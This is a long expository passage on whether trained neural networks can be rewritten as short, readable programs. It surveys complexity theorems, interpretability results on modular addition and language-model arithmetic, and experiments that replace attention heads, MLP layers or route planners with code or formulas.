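If running time doesn't matter, compressing a network that plays a game like Go into a short program is easy and uninformative, because AlphaZero's rules, training code and random seed are enough to regenerate its weights. Suppose a Go network has 20 million weights of 16 bits each, or 40 megabytes. The rules and training code might take 10,000 lines, or 400 kilobytes, and the seed 8 bytes, so the program is about a hundred times shorter than the weights. But if the original training kept 1,000 chips busy for two weeks, one chip would need about 38 years to repeat it before playing the first move.

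The recipe is also readable, but it doesn't make the skill transparent. A programmer couldn't edit the recipe to change how the network plays a particular opening, because she couldn't predict the effect of an edit without retraining.

Legg's small predictor is a fixed program that, given enough time, can learn any sequence a computer could generate at a reasonable speed. So if running time is unlimited, a short learner is enough for any of these sequences, and its length doesn't indicate how difficult the task is.

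For a language model, the recipe doesn't help even without a time limit, because it includes the training text. Ten trillion tokens at about four characters each come to 40 terabytes. If a good compressor reduced this to a fifth, it would still take up 8 terabytes, more than three times the size of Ergo's 2.2-terabyte file. The weights are a shorter description than the data they came from, but probably not the shortest. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, Ergo's weights would hold at most about 500 gigabytes of information.

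Nobody has proved that a program must exceed a certain length to play Go at AlphaZero's level in, say, one second per move on a given computer. Such a proof would settle the question for Go, but mathematicians don't know how to prove results of this kind. A counting argument shows that almost every large table of ones and zeros needs a large circuit, but it doesn't identify any particular table that does. For functions that someone can explicitly define and efficiently check, the best general proofs show only that a circuit needs a few times as many two-input gates as it has inputs. So the main evidence that no short, fast program can play Go this well is still that people have failed to find one.

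### Which length each theorem bounds

Extra conditions can only lengthen the shortest program, so a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity also holds for the other two lengths, but an upper bound doesn't.

| Result | What it limits | Which lengths it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | The shortest predictor that can learn every sequence up to n bits | A lower limit on all three, but for the learning program, not the trained weights |
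| Chatterjee and Sudijono | The shortest network that fits data from a short program | An upper limit on length when running time hardly counts |
| Feldman | How many once-seen labels a near-optimal learner must fit | A lower limit on all three if the labels follow no rule; no limit if they follow a rule that is too hard to find |
| Dębowski | How fast the number of facts in a text can grow | A lower limit on all three only if language really does keep revealing independent facts |
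| Regenerating a self-play network | The shortest description of its weights | An upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity only |

The lower limits in this table all come from information that a program must contain because it can't work it out. They are strongest for facts and rare cases, and weak for skills such as Go, where the rules determine the best moves. They apply equally to a program that is merely fast and one that people can also understand. No theorem yet limits how much longer a program must be for people to understand it, because "transparent" has no agreed mathematical definition. Whether a program is transparent depends on what a competent reader can explain and predict.

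## Networks that have been fully decoded, and how far the result carries over

The theorems do not establish whether a particular trained network contains a short program. Researchers have answered that question for a few small networks by working out what every important part does. The best-known one adds numbers modulo 113, a task that can be described by a one-line rule or a table of 12,769 sums.

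### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums. It has about 227,000 weights, going by the dimensions they give. It memorised the training sums within 1,400 passes through them, but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes it quite suddenly got nearly all of those right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it was adding.

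The network places each number at an angle on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On one of the circles it uses, each number sits 14/113 of a full turn, or 44.6°, past the one before. Subtracting 113 therefore goes back exactly 14 full turns and leaves the angle unchanged. On this circle, 100 is at 140° and 50 is at 70°. These angles add up to 210°, which is the angle of 37, and 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113.

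A network has no direct way of adding angles, because it stores a point on a circle as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. It gets the coordinates of the sum from two school identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These need products of numbers that depend on the input. Attention heads supply them by multiplying the information they collect by weights that also depend on the input, and the neurons complete the calculation. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer is at an angle of zero, so it scores 1.

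On a single circle, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. On the circle with 44.6° steps, 45 is only 3° from the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic one, and adds up the scores. On the circle with the multiple 35, the numbers 37 and 45 are 172° apart, so 45 scores −0.99. Only 37 has a cosine of 1 on every circle, so if all five circles count equally, its total is 5, while 45 gets about 1.4.

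Nanda and colleagues tested this account by substituting parts of it for parts of the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines. Accuracy didn't change, and the loss rose by 3%. Removing the five key frequencies from the output reduced the network to chance, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. Replacing the whole output with a sum of five cosines, which has only five adjustable coefficients, cut the loss to about a fifth of the network's own. The loss was already tiny, so the improvement has no practical value, but it is very good evidence that the formula leaves out nothing essential to the network's performance.

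Four more networks of the same design, started from different random weights, learned the same method, each with three or four circles and different multiples. All of them were trained with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. During training, the circle method developed alongside the memorised answers. The penalty then removed the memorised answers because the circle method gets the right answers with smaller weights. Without weight decay or some similar penalty, the networks never switched from memorised answers to the circle method.

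### Other ways to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. They also trained a version whose attention gives every position the same fixed weight, so it can't multiply the two inputs together. This network got every sum right using a previously undescribed method, which they call the Pizza.

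The Pizza also starts by placing both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all come to 4 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network only has to find which line through the centre the midpoint is on. This works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. Using several circles compensates for this. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's outputs on each circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

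The Pizza is also a short procedure, so the finding is consistent with the idea that networks contain compact algorithms. But Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers with different widths, depths and attention strengths, and looked at the ones that got every test sum right. Only 34% of those with one layer had arranged the numbers in circles, as had between 6% and 12% of those with two, three or four layers. The rest had arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the methods these networks used for later work.

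Their definition of a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used something close to one. They also deliberately varied the designs, whereas Nanda and colleagues' five matching runs shared a single design. Even so, addition modulo 59 is about as favourable a task as anyone could choose, and the well-understood methods covered only a minority of the networks that had mastered it. The one-line rule for modular addition could replace any of these networks, but nobody can write down how most of them compute the answer.

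### From recurrent networks to Python

Decoding the modular addition network took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process with a method called MIPS. It works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward as memory.

For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, so MIPS converts the weights into a simpler equivalent set and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number. It then runs the network on examples and records the network's memory. If the recorded states fall into tight clusters, MIPS tries to label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The labels allow the network to be described by a table listing which state follows from each state and input. MIPS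 then looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and writes them into a Python program.

For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits. One was the output digit and the other was the carry, so the program it wrote carries a one the way children learn to at school. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers, including numbers longer than any in the tests, which testing the network itself could not have guaranteed.

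The tidying step makes the programs much easier to read. On the task of adding up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS with tidying produced a program that stores those numbers and adds them. Without tidying, it produced a program about as long but full of constants such as 190, 472 and 483, whose purpose is hard to guess.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when it had to write a program from examples, and it failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate applies only to tasks that small networks can master.

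Some failures came from noise. Because a few entries in the table were wrong, no exact formula fitted, although a person looking at the table could often see what the formula should be. In other cases the network's memory held continuous quantities, which MIPS can't label with whole numbers. Michaud and colleagues say many failures were near misses. The failed tasks include finding the largest number so far and keeping a running total modulo 7, which a programmer could write in a line or two. So the 30 failures show the limits of the extraction method and are very weak evidence about whether short programs exist.

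Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, handled continuous quantities by changing the network instead of the extraction method. They designed a transformer in which each attention head ends up copying a single value and each small arithmetic unit usually takes two numbers. After training, an automatic search can find a formula for each unit separately. The method performed comparably to MIPS on tasks both can attempt, and it also worked on tasks with continuous intermediate values. However, it requires training a network of this design from the start, so it can't decode existing models. For ordinary small transformers, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs as short as three lines, but only from networks that also handled inputs longer than those in their training data.

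### Arithmetic in language models

Each of these networks learned a single task. Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and the mechanisms researchers find inside them are much less tidy.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They identified the parts that matter by replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different prompt and measuring how far the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, these parts accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on prompts it answers correctly. Within those parts, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough, or 3,200 for each arithmetic operation.

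Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. No single neuron gives the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets all three boosts. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor memorise the sums.

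If each neuron became one line of code, the program for addition would have about 3,200 lines. By this account, training found a set of rules far shorter than a table of the roughly half a million pairs of whole numbers that add up to 1,000 or less, but thousands of times longer than the instruction to add.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types such as "the answer is in this range", but they counted a neuron as matching a type if the prompts that activated it overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%. A program built only from the type labels could therefore be much less accurate than the neurons.

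*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports instead that language models represent numbers on a helix, a coil that circles while advancing in one direction, and add them by a version of the Clock. In the model it examines most closely, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a description of the helix with nine parameters fitted the model's internal activity better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The paper found the same helix for the sum in all three models it examined, and treats this as compelling evidence that all three use the Clock.

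That evidence is stronger on how the models store the sum than on how they calculate it. A model could produce a helix for 158 by rotating one number by the other, as the Clock does, or through thousands of neurons that each move the result slightly toward the right answer. The two papers may also be describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 could be responding to one stretch of the helix, in which case the 3,200 rules would be pieces of a much shorter procedure.

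### Proofs and leftovers

An explanation that covers 96% of a model's behaviour leaves the other 4% unexplained, and that part might contain serious mistakes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests explanations more strictly, by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Researchers write a verifier, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a level of accuracy the network is certain to reach.

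The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which takes 16.8 million runs for a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A good explanation of how the network works lets the verifier skip most of these runs, but a poor one gives a guarantee far below the network's real accuracy. In experiments on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was structureless errors, the small differences between the real weights and the explanation that follow no pattern.

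Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.5, and the explanation leaves out 100 small effects of 0.01 each. If the effects push in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1, and the right answer stays ahead. A proof can't assume random directions, so it must either allow for all 100 effects pushing against the right answer, a total of 1.0, or calculate them for each input, which makes the proof longer. The paper suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

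The leftovers resemble the random exceptions in the corrupted addition table, but a program that only has to match the network's accuracy can omit them if they don't affect the answers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, omitting them improved the loss. Structureless leftovers are therefore a bigger problem for proving something about the original network than for writing a short replacement.

Some parts of a network that an explanation leaves out turn out to have a structure. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the neurons in a modular addition network, each of which computes a wave that is cut off below zero and shifted by its own amount. A single neuron looks rather arbitrary, but the sum of the neurons approximates an integral, in the way that many thin strips approximate the area under a curve. The exact integral is the cosine that the method needs. This explanation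 let the researchers bound the error for every input at once, in time proportional to the number of parameters. The language models' arithmetic neurons might have a similar pattern, but nobody has shown that they do.

### A program as long as the network

One way to avoid leaving parts of a network unexplained is to translate it node by node. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) does this with logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules. The system works backwards from the output. At each layer, it uses a standard rule-learning algorithm to find which thresholds in the previous layer predict the result, then repeats the process for those thresholds until it reaches the input. The size of the finished program is proportional to that of the network, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that the program may be hard to read.

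Tests of the system used synthetic data with ten features. In one set, the label depends on only two features and is 1 if exactly one of them rounds to 1. The best network got 96.3% right, and the program extracted from it got 94%. In a harder set, where the label depends on three features, the network got 91.9% and the program 83.4%. The rule that generated the labels fits on one line and gets all of them right, so the extracted program was longer and less accurate than it had to be.

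The program's length comes from the translation. When Trieu and Son cut the hidden layer for the harder task from 128 nodes to 10, the network scored 92.1% and its program 82.8%, almost the same as before. A program proportional in length to the network would have been about 13 times shorter. The network still helped in finding the rule, since a decision tree, a common kind of readable model, scored only 52.3% when trained directly on the harder data, barely better than guessing.

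### What the clean cases have in common

| Network and task | What pushed training towards a simple solution | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | Penalty on large weights | A formula with five cosines and a lower loss than the network |
| Transformers of many designs, addition modulo 59 | Penalty on large weights, but often more layers or weaker attention | A known method in 34% of one-layer networks and 6–12% of deeper ones |
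| Small recurrent networks, list tasks | Search for the smallest network that makes no mistakes | Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks |
| Language models, arithmetic | Nothing specific to arithmetic | About 3,200 neurons per operation, mostly with simple rules |
| Small networks, labels set by two or three features | Nothing specific | A program proportional to the network and 1 to 10 points less accurate |

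Every task in the table has a rule that a programmer could write in a few lines, so a short rule is not enough to make a network readable. The clean results come mostly from networks whose training strongly favoured simple solutions, through a penalty, a very small size or a restrictive design. This pattern is loose, because the networks also differ in size and in the tools researchers used on them. The best controlled evidence is Nanda and colleagues' finding that their networks never moved beyond memorising without the penalty.

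All the networks in the table that researchers have decoded completely do tasks for which people already had a short program, so the table can't show what happens when a task has no short rule. The Pizza was a new procedure for one of these familiar tasks. Induction heads and curve detectors are only small parts of the networks they come from.

To show that the clean cases are typical, researchers would have to choose the networks before knowing whether anyone could decode them, and publish the failures. Michaud and colleagues came fairly close, but they used the smallest networks that worked. A better test would be to train ordinary networks of many sizes on each task, from ten thousand weights to ten million, and measure the length of the extracted program at a fixed accuracy. If the length stayed the same, it would depend on the task, not the network's size. If the length grew with the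 network, then either the extraction method is wasteful, as Trieu and Son's appears to be, or larger networks use longer methods.

Arithmetic in language models is a quicker test, because the models make mistakes. Researchers could use a formula based on the helix, with a handful of parameters, to predict which sums a model gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. If the predictions were good, the thousands of heuristic neurons would look like parts of one compact algorithm. If the predictions improved only as researchers added hundreds of separate rules, the bag of heuristics would be the better description.

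The most important result would be a short program for a task that nobody can yet write one for, such as judging a Go position or telling a beagle from a foxhound. The program would have to match the network on new examples, be far shorter than the weights, and be clear enough for a reader to follow. One such program would be more informative than decoding another hundred networks that do addition.

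## How much performance survives when parts of a network are replaced by readable code

Nobody has decoded an entire large language model, but researchers can test an explanation of one part. They replace that part with readable code, such as a program that does the job of one attention head, and measure how much worse the network performs. This test is more demanding than asking whether an explanation sounds right, because any mistake in the code passes into the later layers.

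The usual measure for language models is perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

The test needs controls. Suppose replacing a head with a program raises perplexity from 10 to 10.2. If deleting the head also gives 10.2, the head did almost nothing, and an empty program would have done as well. If deleting it gives 14, the program has avoided 95% of the damage. Researchers delete a part by setting its output to zero or freezing it at its average value. They can also insert a wrong substitute, such as a program written for a different kind of head. If the wrong substitute works equally well, the network's performance doesn't depend on what the program computes.

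### Python programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applied the test to attention heads in ordinary language models. A head's attention pattern is a table of how much weight each token gives to every token in the text, and each token's weights add up to 1. Hayes and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 write Python functions that take only the text and return the table.

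Researchers recorded the patterns of all 1,664 attention heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B on simple children's stories. For each head, they put the largest 2.5% of the attention weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and asked Claude for a function that would reproduce the pattern. They scored the function, showed Claude the examples where it did best and worst, and asked for one revision. They kept whichever version did better on new stories. The whole library took fewer than 4,000 attempts and cost about $150.

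The score measures the overlap between the two tables by dividing the sum of the smaller weights in each pair by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts everything on the first. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the overlap is 54%, even though 70% of the program's attention matches the head's.

Hayes and colleagues then tried every program written for a model on every head in that model. The best program for a head was nearly always one written for another head (95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama). This suggests that heads share a modest number of common patterns, which would make a short description easier to write. Many of these patterns are very simple. For example, a large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

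The paper's summary figures conflict. The abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs, but the body counts 1,664, one per head. Both could be right if the abstract counts programs per model (at most 704) or only those that ended up as some head's best fit, though the paper doesn't explain. The overlap scores are harder to reconcile. The body gives averages of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, while an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. The abstract reports a median "as high as 70%". If Llama-3B had a median of 70% and an average of 79%, the better-fitting half of its heads would average at least 88%, yet the appendix describes its scores as "generally moderate". The lower figures are safer to rely on. Overlap scores of 61% to 79% mean the programs put roughly 76% to 88% of the attention in the right places.

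Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. According to the abstract, replacing 25% of the heads caused an average perplexity increase "as low as" 16% across three models, on the same kind of stories used to write the programs. It is unclear whether 16% is the typical increase or the lowest. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, so the content of the programs clearly matters.

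Deletion is the more informative control. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads did more damage than replacing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced were mostly heads that contribute very little. Replacing such a head with a program is harmless, but the program explains almost none of the model's competence.

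The question-answering results have the same weakness. On six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, the models kept their scores when programs replaced up to 30–40% of the heads. But deleting the same heads gave nearly identical scores until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. Each score is also based on only 200 questions, so a drop of three points could be chance.

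The programs also replace only part of what a head does. In the earlier example of "Nora Blick phoned and Nora", the attention pattern directs the head to "Blick", but trained weights still determine what information it copies from there. In GPT-2 small, the weights that compute the patterns of all 144 heads make up about 11% of the model, so replacing a quarter of the heads removes less than 3% of its weights. Each replacement still saves a lot of space, since one head's pattern weights take up about 200 kilobytes at 16 bits each and a typical program probably takes up three or four. But the programs can call spaCy, a language-processing library that analyzes grammar with its own trained model, so some of the readable code may depend on unreadable weights.

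### Formulas for whole layers

Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers, blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) replaced some of these MLP layers with formulas. Their software records a component's inputs and outputs, then searches for a formula that links them. It keeps a population of candidate formulas, changes them at random, combines pieces of good ones, and favours those that are both accurate and short.

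The method does very well on small networks trained on physics. Tan and colleagues trained networks to predict how particles move, using a separate component for the force between each pair. The formulas they fitted to that component matched the true force law in all four systems, which included springs and electric charges. On a chaotic system, formulas predicted 200 new trajectories much better than the network they replaced. These networks were designed so that one component learned one relationship. Tan and colleagues warn that without such constraints, a network may spread a single relationship over many components, none of which would have a meaningful formula.

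Language models have no such constraint. The one they used, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 28 MLP layers, each of which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. A formula search can't handle that many variables, so Tan and colleagues reduced the inputs to the 32 combinations that vary most and the outputs to 8. They then fitted eight formulas to each layer. They replaced the layers in order, beginning with those that did the least damage, and compared the result with deleting the layers and with keeping the original neurons but limiting them to the same 32 inputs and 8 outputs. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, and it rose by these amounts:

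| MLP layers changed | Formulas | Deletion | Original neurons, reduced inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 10.06 |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 58.73 |

Replacing one layer with formulas avoided only about a fifth of the damage that deleting it causes. Since the formulas did as well as the original neurons under the same reduction, Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction, rather than the formulas, causes most of the loss. That is fair, but it means the formulas reproduce a layer that has already lost about four-fifths of its contribution. Nobody knows whether the rest has a compact formula. Choosing the 32 inputs better might help, because the combinations that vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most.

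Replacing some layers severely hurt performance. In the second layer, reducing the inputs and outputs raised perplexity by 4.8 points, but adding the formulas raised it by 1,982.

Each replaced layer has about 41 million weights. Its substitute has eight formulas and about 65,000 numbers for converting the inputs and outputs, so it is more than 600 times shorter. It isn't very readable, though, because each variable in the formulas is an unnamed mixture of 1,536 internal quantities.

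Replacing four layers also made the model 9.8% faster. Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven layers replaced are among the best available combinations of speed and perplexity for models of this size, but in their own measurements Llama-3.2-1B is faster and has lower perplexity than the versions with six and seven layers replaced. The comparison is rough because perplexities aren't strictly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

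### A route planner rebuilt from rules

Replacement has worked much better for networks with a narrow job. In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) imitated POMO and LEHD, two networks that plan routes one stop at a time. One task is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. The other adds a delivery vehicle with limited capacity.

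The substitute is a collection of short programs that each score the possible next stops. One gives higher scores to isolated cities, which could require a long detour later, and another leaves cities near the start for the end of the tour. A small neural network, the router, sets each program's weight at each step, and the combined weighted scores determine the next stop. During training, a language model rewrites programs that don't match the original network, and the system adds programs for situations that no existing one handles and removes redundant ones.

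On the city task, the mixture chose the same next stop as the original network about 94–95% of the time. The baseline is high, because always going to the nearest unvisited city matches about 83% of the decisions in the tours that Duan and colleagues analysed. On the delivery task, agreement was about 85–87%. The mixture's routes were 2.6% to 3.9% longer than the original networks' when each system built a single route, and at most 2.2% longer when each could search among several. Single programs written and tuned by GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1 produced routes 8% to 16% longer without search.

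Duan and colleagues also measured how the result depends on the amount of code. On the 100-city task, cutting the programs that imitate POMO from 537 statements to 51 raised the gap in route length with search from 0.03% to 0.58%. For LEHD, cutting them from 419 statements to 49 raised it from 0.17% to 0.33%. About 50 statements are therefore enough to reproduce nearly all of the performance, as should be the case for a skill without a long tail.

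The programs also worked outside the conditions the original network was trained for. With 500 cities, the mixture's routes were about 15% shorter than POMO's, though about 5% longer than those of LEHD, which is designed to handle different sizes. When all the cities lay in a thin diagonal band, the mixture's routes were 24% longer than those of a strong conventional solver. Duan and colleagues read the programs, saw that none of them saved any cities for the return, and cut the gap to 7% by adding rules for going out along one side of the band and back along the other. Adding a similar preference to the original network's scores only reduced its gap from 38% to 37%.

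The remaining obstacle is the router, whose internal workings nobody can read. The router can't account for all of the performance, because when Duan and colleagues trained one over a fixed set of expert-written programs, the routes for the 100-city task were 16% longer than POMO's, compared with 3.8% when the programs could change. But they believe a readable router would need to be fairly expressive. The mixture also imitates the original network's choices without showing how the network makes them.

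In similar work on small classifiers, Suh and Jha (*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, 2026) trained networks of two-input logic gates to imitate ordinary neural networks on 20 tasks with tabular data. Imitation improved the logic networks' performance by up to 15%, though the benefit varied between tasks. Some logic networks did better than the networks they imitated.

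### Features with names

Another approach is to rewrite a model's activity in terms of concepts that people can name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activity at one point in a model into thousands or millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active only on text about bridges, for example. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original activity from these features. When the rebuilt activity replaces the original in the model, any drop in performance shows how much the features missed.

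In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4. They expressed the loss with an autoencoder in place as the amount of compute needed to train a model to the same loss. A small rise in loss can be a serious setback, because each further improvement takes much more training. If ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss by a tenth, for example, a substitute that raises the loss by about a tenth undoes most of that training. The figure usually quoted is that GPT-4, with its largest autoencoder in place at one layer, performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

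An autoencoder describes what the model's activity contains at one point but not how the model computed it. The description is also long. An autoencoder with 32,768 features for just one layer of GPT-2 small would have about 50 million weights, two-fifths as many as the whole model.

*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider layer that has few active features and is trained to produce the same output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a version in which each feature can contribute to all later layers, and used it to replace every MLP layer in an 18-layer language model. With 10 million features, the resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They chose prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident,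 so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

Even so, the replacement disagrees with the original model on half of the difficult cases, which is a large loss, and errors build up from layer to layer. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but the corrections themselves are unexplained. The method also keeps the original attention patterns, so it can't explain why an induction head attends to particular tokens.

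The substitute is also very large. If each layer's activity is 1,000 numbers wide, 10 million such features take roughly 100 billion numbers to specify, far more than a small 18-layer model is likely to have. The features are easier to read than neurons because only about a hundred are active on each token, but together they form a much longer description.

### Networks trained with few connections

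The alternative is to train a readable network from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a reader to follow.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it, freezing everything else at its average activity. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Deleting only these parts severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the networks relied on them. The part that handles quotation marks needs nine connections. One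 neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text.

Another circuit passes a stricter test of transparency, since the researchers could use it to predict mistakes. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model underestimate how deeply the brackets were nested. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in models like these can each be explained separately, which isn't true of ordinary models.

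Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because the circuits seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

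It isn't clear whether a sparse model is a shorter description than an ordinary model of the same ability. When one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording the position of each non-zero weight takes about 11 bits on top of its value. Gao and colleagues don't compare file sizes.

### The substitutes compared

| Work | What the researchers replaced | Performance lost | Is the substitute shorter? |
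|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | Attention patterns of 25% of heads | Perplexity up by 16% or more; deletion costs about the same in TinyLlama | Yes, perhaps 50 times per head in GPT-2, but this covers under 3% of the model |
| Tan and colleagues | 1, 4 or 10 of 28 MLP layers | Perplexity up by 4%, 24% or 183% | Yes, over 600 times per layer |
| Duan and colleagues | All the decisions of a route planner | Routes up to 3.9% longer, or up to 2.2% with search | The code is short, but the router is still a neural network |
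| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | Activity at one layer of GPT-4 | Equivalent to about 90% of training compute, on the usual figure | No |
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLP layers of an 18-layer model | Different top token on half of selected prompts | No, probably far longer |
| Gao and colleagues | Nothing; they trained a sparse model from scratch | None at equal loss, but 100–1,000 times the computation | Yes for single tasks; unknown for the whole model |

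For the language models in the table, the replacements that are clearly shorter than the original parts cover little of the network or lose a good deal of performance, and the replacements that cover more are longer than the parts they replace. The route planner is an exception, but its task is far narrower than predicting text.

### Replacing a whole model

No one has combined these methods to replace an entire language model. Hayes and colleagues' programs replace only the attention patterns, and Ameisen and colleagues' features replace only the MLP layers. A complete replacement would also need readable versions of the weights that determine what each head copies and the weights that turn tokens into numbers. Each piece would have to work with the imperfect outputs of the others.

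Errors grow quickly when several parts are replaced at once. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the increases in perplexity from replacing each of the ten easiest layers alone add up to about 4.9 points, but replacing all ten together raised perplexity by 19.7 points. To replace all 28 layers with formulas and keep the rise in perplexity to 5%, each layer could add only about 0.17%, even if errors didn't reinforce each other. The best single-layer replacement so far adds 4.1%. Both Hayes and colleagues and Tan and colleagues also replaced the easiest parts first, so replacing the remaining parts would probably reduce performance much more on average.

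Retraining could help recover performance, since SymTorch allows the rest of a network to adjust after a formula replaces one part. But the remaining neurons might take over the replaced part's work, so performance would recover even if the formula hadn't captured the skill. To rule this out, researchers would have to delete the same part without adding a formula, retrain the network in the same way and check that it recovers less.

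Researchers would also need to report the total length of the result, including the code, any libraries it uses and every remaining weight. The most useful measurement is how much performance each extra bit of readable code adds, and Duan and colleagues' comparison of 51 statements with 537 is a small example. If a similar curve for a language model flattened early, it would show that most of the model's competence has a short form. If performance kept improving slowly as the code grew to gigabytes, it would show that the model has a long tail of competence that short code can't capture.

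## How well programs written from scratch match trained networks

Researchers can also look for a short program by writing one for the same task, without examining the network. People wrote such programs by hand for decades before trained networks outperformed them. Now much of the writing is done by AI coding agents, which are language models that write code, run it, read the results and revise it. In these experiments, the agents produce heuristic programs, which follow explicit rules and have no trained weights. If a program matches a network's score within the same computing budget, the program's length is an upper limit on the time-bounded complexity of that competence, however the network works internally.

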